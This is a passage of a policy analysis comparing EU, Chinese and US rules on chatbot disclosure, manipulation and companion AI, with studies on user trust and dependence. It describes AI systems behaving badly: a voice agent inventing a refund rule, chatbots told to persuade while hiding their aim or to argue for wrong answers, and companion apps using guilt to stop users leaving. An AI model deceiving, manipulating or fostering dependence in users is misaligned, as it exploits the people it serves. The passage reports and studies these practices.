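Article 4 of the Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, roughly the knowledge and skills people need to use AI sensibly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them. Under the new text, companies do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones in particular.

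A&O Shearman describes the result as an obligation of means, which requires companies to make an effort but not to achieve a particular outcome. An electricity company could meet it with a short course for its call-centre staff. If the course covered the subjects its AI tools get wrong, it could improve calibration more than a notice would. But nobody has to test whether the course changes how staff rely on the tools, and the duty does not cover the company's customers.

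The change also weakens the case for exempting professional tools from the notice. In its examples of obvious interactions, the Commission assumes "properly trained" staff and health professionals. But Article 4, the Act's general rule on such training, no longer requires the training to succeed.

Article 5(1)(a) bans some forms of manipulation. The Omnibus left that ban unchanged but added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The manipulation ban applies only when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

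These conditions exclude most of the ways a chatbot can mislead people. If a company instructed its voice agent to talk callers out of a €30 refund by inventing a rule, the technique would be deceptive, but the harm to each caller would probably not be significant. If the agent confabulated the rule, the ban would be even harder to apply, because nobody designed the agent to deceive. The Commission stresses, however, that an Article 50 notice does not make an otherwise banned system lawful.

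### Why identity is not enough

Neither the notice nor the ban settles the everyday question of how far to rely on a given answer. Suppose an electricity company's voice agent is right about tariffs 99% of the time and about compensation for power cuts 72% of the time. Two thirds of the questions concern tariffs and the rest concern compensation, so it is right 90% of the time overall. A caller who thinks she is speaking to an employee expects 98% of the answers to be right. Suppose, generously, that when she learns it is an AI, she correctly lowers her estimate to 90%.

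| | Tariffs | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 99% | 72% |
| What she expects if she thinks it is a person | 98% | 98% |
| What she expects if she knows it is an AI | 90% | 90% |

The notice reduces her overestimate of the agent's accuracy on compensation from 26 percentage points to 18. But she now underestimates its accuracy on tariffs by 9 points, and may waste time checking answers that are nearly always right. To correct both errors, she would need to know how the agent's accuracy differs by subject.

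The main argument for Article 50(1) is that people cannot judge how far to trust an AI unless they know it is one. The Commission calls transparency a prerequisite for recognising AI. A caller who thinks the voice is an employee's cannot apply what she has learned about chatbots, and would not realise that a warning about AI often getting compensation wrong applied to her call. She may also want to know for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as not wanting to describe her money troubles to a machine.

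This defence is right, but its strength depends on how many people would otherwise think they were talking to a person. A notice is valuable in a phone call or an email, where a good AI can pass for human. It adds little in a chatbot app, because nearly all users already know they are using an AI and the notice does not help them judge when to believe it.

Even if a general chatbot has no single error rate to disclose, its provider could warn people about its weakest subjects, as the US Energy Department already requires of its contractors.

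### Early experiments found a large cost to disclosure

The best-known experiment on disclosure suggests that a notice can strongly affect how customers respond. Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. When customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling them before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who were told became curt and saw the same chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

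The drop in purchases would suggest severe underreliance only if buying was a good decision, and hanging up on a sales call may be sensible. The experiment did not test whether the chatbot's statements were true. The calls were also highly structured, and the chatbots were much simpler than current ones. The drop was smaller among customers who had used AI before and when the disclosure came late in the call. European companies cannot delay the disclosure in this way, because Article 50(5) requires the notice by the first interaction.

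Later field evidence suggests that disclosure does less harm. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied 11,000 truck drivers who received calls from a Chinese freight platform's voice chatbot. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11%, while making the chatbot sound more human increased it. A company that has to disclose its AI might therefore try to make up for the lost responses with a more human voice, which the Act allows as long as the notice stays clear.

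*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial in which a chatbot introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. On 20 websites, 11.26% of the visitors who engaged with it bought, booked or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with human staff. Tannenbaum's company makes the chatbot. The trial also did not include a version without the disclosure, so it cannot show how the disclosure affected sales. At most, it suggests that a chatbot that says it is an AI can now sell about as well as human staff.

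Knowing that a reply came from an AI may matter most when people want sympathy. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, gave people AI-written replies to their emotional experiences and told them that humans had written some of them. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. A notice therefore changes what people get from such a conversation, even if it doesn't change how they judge facts. Someone who wants to know that another person cares has good reason to value the same words less when a machine wrote them.

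### Disclosing the purpose works better

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a notice modelled on Article 50(1) in the week before the duty took effect. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide this aim. Some participants saw no notice. Others saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. The rest also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would take and the order to hide its aim.

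| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, and the study was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but it added little to what they already knew, since 98% to 99% of participants in every group recognised that they had talked to an AI. Of those who had seen no label, 29.5% falsely remembered one.

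This result casts some doubt on the Commission's strict view of what is obvious, at least for text chatbots. But the participants were adults recruited online, so it does not show that children would recognise a chatbot or that anyone would recognise a good synthetic voice on the phone.

The researchers also told all participants that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Participants therefore knew roughly what the Commission wants agents to disclose, namely that they were dealing with an AI and who was behind it. They became more resistant only when they learned what the AI had been instructed to do. The landlord in the earlier example might likewise know that an agent acts for a prospective tenant but not realise that it has orders to bargain hard and conceal the tenant's budget.

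The chatbot had instructions to use facts, so some participants may have dismissed sound arguments once they knew its purpose. A smaller shift in opinion is therefore not the same as better calibration. The case for disclosing the purpose rests equally on fairness, because people can hardly weigh an argument properly if its source hides its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name sponsors, as a better model than a simple AI label. They also found that disclosure made people view the campaign's methods as less acceptable and favour stronger penalties for it. Few campaigns would therefore disclose voluntarily, so disclosure would have to be mandatory, and someone would need to check that the disclosed instructions were the real ones.

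A vague hint about a chatbot's purpose may not be enough. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a shopping chatbot that promoted certain products, some of them with a "Sponsored" label. Among people who had seen the label, sales fell by five percentage points after the researchers explained the manipulation. Sales fell by almost the same amount among people who had seen no disclosure, so the label had apparently taught shoppers very little. The researchers suspect that people understood that a product was sponsored but did not realise that the chatbot was arguing for it.

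### Trust, reliance and feedback

Even when a disclosure lowers trust, it may change behaviour less. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), researchers revealed a manipulative AI's tactics to some participants. Their trust in its good intentions was 0.84 standard deviations lower than the other participants', but their intention to rely on its advice was only 0.52 lower. Trust in AI in general fell in both groups by the end of the study, which could make people doubt honest systems too.

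Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) knew they were using AI and thought it was bad at mathematics, but they relied on it heavily anyway. One pointed out that at two in the morning there was nobody else to ask, which a disclosure notice cannot change.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether knowing that an adviser is an AI leads to calibrated reliance. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers had instructed some models to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. They did not tell participants that the adviser was an AI, but in one experiment 94% worked it out, so most participants had the knowledge that Article 50(1) is meant to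 give them. Participants also received a warning, similar to those many chatbots display, that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

Disclosure alone was not enough for people to judge when to trust a model. Without feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the model that was always right. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong model persuaded them 21% of the time and the always-right model 67%. Feedback also helped in Shaw and Nave's experiment, which combined immediate feedback with payments. People's trust was still poorly calibrated on questions they felt unsure about. In one experiment, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of people to change their answer to a final question that they had first answered with little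 confidence.

These models were instructed to persuade, and an ordinary chatbot is right far more often, so the figures probably overstate how easily people are misled in daily life. Jones and colleagues also found that people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. This seems to contradict the 2019 sales-call results, but the AI may simply have argued better than the humans.

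After receiving feedback, participants judged fairly accurately how often their adviser had been wrong, but they were much worse at judging why. Those whose model had misled them on purpose thought honest mistakes were about as likely as deliberate deception. A card showing the model's instructions, like the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used, would have helped them tell which it was, but a notice that they were talking to an AI would not.

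## China's rules on generative, labelled and human-like AI services

Like the EU, China requires providers of companion chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI. Chinese providers must also act when they find that a user depends too much on the chatbot. That duty dates from July 2026 and adds to rules on generative AI that began in 2023. The rules protect users and control political content, and a single test sometimes covers both.

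### The 2023 measures

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies and universities that develop generative AI without offering it to the public.

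Article 4 requires providers to take effective measures to make their services more transparent and their output more accurate and reliable. It sets no minimum level of accuracy, so a provider could arguably comply by slightly improving a service that remains inaccurate. It also requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official set of values such as patriotism and harmony, and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or spreads "fake and harmful information".

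Article 9 makes providers legally responsible as producers of online content, which gives them a strong reason to control what their chatbots write. Users can complain to the provider or to the authorities, but the measures themselves do not create a right to damages for someone who acted on a wrong answer.

Article 10 requires providers to prevent "overreliance or addiction" among minors. The drafters probably meant excessive use rather than the acceptance of wrong answers, since they paired overreliance with addiction. The article may therefore not cover a teenager who spends 20 minutes a day copying a chatbot's mistakes into his homework. The Cyber Security Association of China, an industry group, later issued the voluntary *Guidelines for providing generative artificial intelligence services to minors* (2025), which Baidu, Alibaba and other companies helped to draft.

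Under Article 17, providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if their service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The article sets no deadline, though the authorities have generally expected companies to do this before a public launch. The requirement depends on the service's potential influence on public opinion, not on the harm its wrong answers could do.

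### The numerical tests

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is a national standard that gives companies figures to test against. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It grew out of a 2024 technical document of the same title from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee.

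GB/T 45654 is only a recommended standard, as the prefix "GB/T" indicates. Standards with the prefix "GB" are mandatory and have almost the force of law, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. But one stated purpose of GB/T 45654 is to support the filing process, so a company that has to file has good reason to follow it.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
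|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not specified | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
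| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 5% limit for data sources and the 90% threshold for answers are in the main text. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods.

To test the answers of a general chatbot it wants to release, a company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and updates them at least once a month. The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each risk, and the company can choose the rest. The last column shows how many questions from each group would appear, on average, in a random sample of 1,000.

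| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions | Expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist values | 8 | 400 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 225 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 | 50 |
| Violations of other people's rights, including harm to health | 7 | 140 | 70 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful content | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| The company's choice | – | 870 | 435 |

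An answer fails if it contains any of the 31 risks, and the chatbot passes if no more than 100 answers fail. If the company used only the minimum number of questions on accuracy and helpfulness, its chatbot could fail all 20 that appear in the sample and still pass, but it could not pass if it failed all 200 questions on socialist values.

The standard describes the accuracy risk as content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception", and links it to sensitive services such as medical and financial information. Many ordinary errors would not count as failures under this description. For example, a bank chatbot that makes up a transfer fee does not contradict science or mainstream opinion.

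The main text separately requires technical measures to improve accuracy and reliability, but the assessor only checks that the company has them. The test of answers does examine what the model writes, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit need not do. A sample of 1,000 estimates the failure rate to within about two percentage points, much more precisely than the 200 questions in the earlier example of a vendor seeking certification.

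### One test for politics and safety

The 90% mark gives equal weight to very different failures, such as an answer that encourages self-harm and one that harms the "national image". Two chatbots could both score 93%, one because it sometimes gave dangerous health advice and the other because it sometimes criticised the political system. A user would want to know which kind of failure each chatbot had, but the standard does not require companies to publish even the overall score.

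The refusal test is stricter about politics. Three of the 31 risks are plainly political: inciting subversion, endangering national security or image, and undermining national unity or social stability. With the minimum number of questions, these risks would account for about 75 of the 1,000 sampled answers, so a chatbot could fail on all of them and still reach 90%. But they would also account for about 36 of the 300 questions that the model should refuse, so a chatbot that answered all 36 could refuse at most 88% of the sample, short of the required 95%. There is no second test for factual errors.

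The limit on unnecessary refusals helps users because a company cannot pass the test by blocking every sensitive subject. The test questions must cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health, and the model may refuse no more than 15 out of 300.

However, answers about politics and history must avoid the 31 risks, which presumably keeps them close to the official account. This makes it harder for users to calibrate their trust, because they can tell that something is missing when a chatbot refuses to answer, but not when it gives a fluent answer that leaves out the same facts. The same chatbot might be reliable on tax rates and unreliable on recent history, with no difference in tone.

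Companies should also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, update it weekly, and suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content. A chatbot's homepage must show whom and what it is suitable for, and users must be able to find its limitations easily. But an assessor only checks that this information is there, so a general warning might be enough. The EU's AI Act does not require these disclosures of most chatbots.

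Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

### Visible and hidden labels

China's labelling rules took effect on September 1, 2025, eleven months before the EU's. They consist of the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) and a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, which is the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). The rules implement labelling duties from earlier regulations, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). China's standard for testing what an AI writes is only recommended.

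Visible labels can take the form of text, a superscript "AI", a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*. Hidden labels are metadata in the file. When users can download or copy content, the file must also contain a visible label, as Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) notes. Bird & Bird's *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China* identifies four groups with duties:

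| Who | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Companies whose systems generate content | Add visible labels, hidden labels or both, depending on the content |
| Platforms that distribute content | Check for labels and preserve them |
| App stores | Ask whether an app generates AI content, and check its labelling |
| Users who post content | Declare that it is AI-generated |

Unlike the EU's labelling duty, these rules cover platforms that only host content and people who post fakes for personal reasons.

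The labelling rules are weaker on detection. They rely on metadata because many platforms lack the money or skill for complex watermarks, a senior official at the internet regulator explains in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. To keep costs down, the hidden label records only the most recent platform that spread the content, and the rules do not require platforms to detect AI content.

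Someone who wants to deceive can therefore remove the hidden label by taking a screenshot, crop out the visible one and not declare that the content is AI-generated. The official also reports that labelling has spread quickly, which is good evidence that companies are complying but not that readers have become better at judging what is true.

### Rules for human-like services

On December 27, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, asked for comments on draft rules for companion services. It issued the final measures with four other government bodies on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15.

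The draft covered services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally (Cyberspace Administration of China, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, warned that the draft could significantly burden the makers of chatbots as well as companions. The final text covers only "continuous" emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the text expressly excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research if they involve no such interaction. It is unclear how this applies to a general assistant that a lonely user talks to every night.

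The Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the final measures, sets out what providers must do:

| Situation | The provider's duty |
|---|---|
| Someone signs up | Collect necessary details, such as age and a guardian or emergency contact |
| Someone uses the service | Make clear that it is an AI |
| Two hours of continuous use | Remind the user of the time, and again every two hours |
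| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Show a prominent reminder, such as a pop-up, that an AI generated the content |
| Extreme mood swings | Generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
| Clear signs of suicide or self-harm, or a major financial loss | Offer help and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact |
| The user asks to leave | Stop promptly, without prolonging the conversation |
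| The user is a minor | Offer no virtual partner or relative, and get a parent's consent for other companions if the child is under 14 |

Latham & Watkins' summary links the two-hour reminder to signs of dependence, but Article 18 of the translated text applies it to all continuous use.

The exit rule may be the easiest to enforce, since an inspector can type "goodbye" and check whether the service lets the user leave. The pop-up is less promising because people who chose an AI companion already know it is an AI, and the AI label that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested made no meaningful difference.

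Article 8 bans providers from pandering to users so much that the users become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. This comes close to a ban on sycophancy, which few laws mention. But it concerns emotional harm, so it would probably not cover an AI companion that agreed with a user's false beliefs about medicine. The article also bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and damages their lawful interests. Unlike the EU's ban on manipulation, this ban does not require the harm to be significant.

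The same article bans political content, including "historical nihilism", an official term for accounts of history that reject the Communist Party's version. An AI companion must therefore comfort a distressed user while staying within political limits.

Providers must assess the safety of a service when they launch it, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They must send the provincial internet regulator a report that covers how long people use the service, how old they are and how the provider handles emergencies. This gives regulators some data on users' behaviour, which most of the American and European rules do not require, but the data do not include how often users believe false statements.

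Fines are small, with a maximum of 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if the violation harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also stop the service, which would be a greater threat to a large company.

### Dependence and privacy

The measures do not define "excessive dependence". Suppose a man talks to an AI companion for three hours every evening in the month after his wife's death, while a woman consults hers for five minutes before every decision. The man gets the two-hour reminder and the woman never does, although she may be more dependent. A provider could identify dependence from hours of use, message counts or the content of conversations, and each method would flag different people.

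The draft would have made providers assess users' emotions and level of dependence, according to The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction*. The final text has no such explicit duty, and requires a pop-up only when the provider "discovers" signs of dependence. Providers can hardly escape this requirement by not monitoring conversations, because they must also be able to warn users about dependence and promptly identify risks to their safety. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported that the rules require platforms to detect emotional distress.

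Monitoring would produce many false alarms even with a good detector. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, of whom 100 are in a life-threatening crisis. The detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- correct alarms: 100 × 90% = 90
- false alarms: 99,900 × 1% = 999
- share of alarms that are correct: 90 ÷ 1,089 = 8%

If the provider acted on every alarm, about 11 in 12 calls to a relative would be mistaken. The measures require contact only when the signs of crisis are clear, so a careful provider would have staff review the alarms first. That would prevent many mistaken calls, but strangers would read some of the users' most private conversations.

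The case for intervening is strong when a user threatens suicide to an AI that poses as a close friend, but much weaker when the emergency is financial. A man who tells his AI companion that he has lost his savings on shares may not want the provider to contact his family. If users know this can happen, they might also stop confiding in the companion, and the provider would then fail to identify those who most need help.

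The measures require providers to secure conversation data, let users copy and delete it, and withhold it from third parties unless the law provides otherwise or the rights holder agrees. Providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information. However, they must cooperate with official inspections, and the 2023 measures require them to report users' illegal activities to the authorities. The state could therefore obtain records that a company keeps to protect a distressed user.

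Dong and Wang (2026), legal scholars at Xiamen University, criticise the rules for defining concepts loosely and relying on a single criterion to identify vulnerable people. They propose a general definition with listed examples, and want the rules to consider users' mental state. Clearer definitions would help companies and users. Considering mental state could protect vulnerable adults whom age-based rules miss, but providers would need to learn even more about their users' mental health.

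Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, defends a broader role for the state and compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. Xin argues that the American approach leaves the relationship up to the user and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach recognises that users are vulnerable and considers their relationships with other people. This is a fair reason to regulate AI companions before a crisis, but it does not settle how much a company should know about a user's feelings.

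### Public trust in generative AI in China

Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure trust in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*. They tested 14 statements on 127 people, interviewed 68 students and teachers at a high school, and then surveyed 934 adults in December 2025. They also collected 595,403 posts about generative AI from the social network Weibo, written between January 2023 and September 2024.

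The final questionnaire has ten statements about three kinds of trust. Instrumental trust is about whether the AI is capable and consistent, relational trust is about whether it seems caring and socially competent, and transparency-grounded trust is about whether explanations and sources would make people trust it more.

People with higher overall scores used AI more often and for more purposes. Scores were most strongly linked to how well people thought they understood AI. The survey cannot show whether knowledge leads to trust, whether trust leads to use, or whether confident people give higher ratings on everything.

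The overall score is also hard to interpret. A sceptic could strongly agree with one of the transparency statements, "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs." Someone who scores 2 out of 5 on capability and care but 5 on transparency gets an overall score of 3, the same as someone who scores 3 on all three. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond differently to these conditional statements. When the researchers analysed the three kinds of trust together, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often, which would fit a group still waiting for better evidence.

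One of the statements used to measure relational trust is "Generative AI tools care about my well-being and health", and agreeing with it raises a person's trust score. But companion users who believe this may be the people the 2026 measures aim to protect. If the pop-ups worked, relational trust might fall, and that could be a good result.

On Weibo, the share of posts about work and productivity fell by about 8 percentage points over the period, while the share about emotional interaction rose by about 4. This shift gives some support to regulators' interest in companions. 83% of the posts about misinformation and deepfakes were negative. After adjusting for topic and search terms, the researchers found no systematic shift in overall attitudes. The 2023 measures took effect during this period, but the researchers did not test their influence, and the data would not include posts that Weibo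 had removed before collection.

The 934 survey participants had an average age of 29, and two thirds had at least a bachelor's degree. Lai and colleagues also cite a nationally representative study that found "vigilant trust", a mixture of favourable expectations and continuing awareness of risks. Neither finding shows whether people reject wrong answers, and Lai and colleagues recommend that future research compare trust scores with how people actually check and rely on AI.

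The interviews come closest to describing calibrated trust. One participant had few worries about accuracy in AI-written fiction but was much more sceptical of AI-written news about public affairs. Another used AI drafts for unimportant work and checked specialised answers against academic sources. If they do what they described, their reliance varies with the task and the stakes, and a single trust score cannot capture that variation.

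## US state laws on companion chatbots and lawsuits over safety claims

Several American states have passed laws about emotional entanglement with chatbots, which NIST's generative AI profile discusses in only one sentence. Like China's measures on human-like services, these laws deal more with dependence and crises than with wrong answers. State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI under general consumer-protection laws. Their suits do concern wrong answers, because they accuse the company of encouraging people to trust ChatGPT more than it deserves.

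### What California and New York require

New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025. California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) three weeks earlier, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Both laws place duties on the operator, meaning whoever provides the chatbot to users in the state. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* covers suicide and self-harm, and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) covers notices.

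| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to adults | Only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human | At the start, but no more than once a day, and every three hours of continuing use |
| Notice to minors | Always, plus a reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Same as for adults |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol for preventing harmful content and referring users to crisis services | A protocol for detecting warning signs and referring users to crisis services |
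| Sexual content | Reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images and suggestions from minors | No rule |
| Reports | Every year from July 2027 | None |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general |

An adult who uses an app that plainly calls itself an AI may therefore never see a notice in California, but sees one every day in New York. California's rules for minors apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, which gives companies some reason not to find out. California also requires operators to tell all users that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors.

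Each operator will report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing its protocols and stating how many times it referred someone to a crisis service. The office must publish data from these reports. The referral counts will be hard to interpret, because an app with 10,000 referrals may have more users in distress than an app with 1,000, or just more users or a more sensitive detector. California requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but they do not have to report how many people they missed, how many they flagged by mistake or how dependent their users are.

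The most unusual part of California's law is that it lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. An operator that failed to tell 50,000 users it knew to be minors that they were talking to an AI would owe at least $50 million if all of them could prove an injury, though many would struggle to. People can sue under SB 243 only for violations of it, and it does not require a chatbot's statements to be true. Someone who followed a companion chatbot's bad advice about medicines would have to sue under other laws, which SB 243 leaves intact.

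New York leaves enforcement of its companion chatbot law to the attorney general, who can investigate operators and seek court orders, according to a legal guide on Mondaq. Courts can impose penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Users who never got the required notice cannot sue under the law themselves.

### Whether ChatGPT is a companion

The two states define a companion chatbot differently, and the difference matters most for general assistants. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of what its maker intended. It covers a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over several interactions.

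ChatGPT probably meets that test. It converses fluently about personal subjects, and since 2024 its memory feature has let it refer to past conversations. California excludes bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, but people use ChatGPT for many other purposes too. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also warns that the law may cover chatbots not designed purely for social use.

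*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It applies only to systems designed to do all three. ChatGPT can do the first and third, but it is debatable whether OpenAI designed it to ask about users' emotions unprompted.

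New York also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could cite its own figures, reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), showing that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. A regulator could respond by citing advertisements that offer help with self-care. California's law might therefore cover a chatbot conversation that New York's does not.

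A definition based on capability is better suited to general assistants, because people can become attached to a product sold for homework. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. California's approach also covers a great many conversations in which the user isn't attached to the chatbot, though the notices it requires are mostly cheap to provide.

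### Laws passed in 2026

Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in 2026 that take effect on January 1, 2027. Oregon's SB 1546 resembles California's law and also lets injured people claim $1,000 per violation. Washington's HB 2225 goes further, requiring a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours, or every hour for minors, and letting users sue under the state's consumer-protection act.

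Washington also bans manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged, such as excessive praise meant to build attachment, or feigned loneliness and guilt when the user tries to leave. This rule restricts what the chatbot does, so it does not depend on the user noticing or heeding a warning. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps and found that more than a third drew a manipulative reply, such as an appeal to guilt. In their experiments, such replies increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times.

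Legislators in California and New York have also considered stricter rules. A bill described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee would require operators to prevent sexually explicit exchanges with minors, whereas SB 243 requires only reasonable measures to prevent them. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* would prohibit companion features considered unsafe for minors.

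### What trials show about dependence

Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the best-known trial of emotional dependence on chatbots, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down.

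The assigned mode and topic made little consistent difference. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier and more dependent, whichever group they were in. They also spent less time with other people and reported more problematic use. Those who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more dependent on it.

The trial did not randomise how much participants used the chatbot, so it cannot prove that heavy use makes people lonely, although it is often cited as proof. Lonely people may instead talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one for a month is better or worse than not using one. The average participant used ChatGPT for a little over five minutes a day, far less than the people legislators worry about.

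Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing the cause in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025). They adjusted a model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and ran randomised trials with 3,532 people, some lasting a month. People became most attached to the versions that did so moderately, and less attached to those that did so most strongly. A month of conversations brought no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health. A company that tuned its chatbot to maximise attachment could therefore succeed without making its users better off.

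Other experiments have found a benefit over shorter periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that a conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as one with another person, and that users felt less lonely after each daily session over a week. The results are compatible if the relief is real but brief. Nobody has yet followed a randomised group for a year, which is the evidence legislators would most like to have.

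None of these studies counted how many wrong answers the attached users accepted. Attachment and overreliance are separate problems, since a person may be attached to a companion chatbot and still check its tax advice. The MIT trial found a link between trust and dependence, which suggests that attachment and overreliance often occur together, but the researchers measured trust only with a questionnaire.

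### Reminding people that the partner is not human

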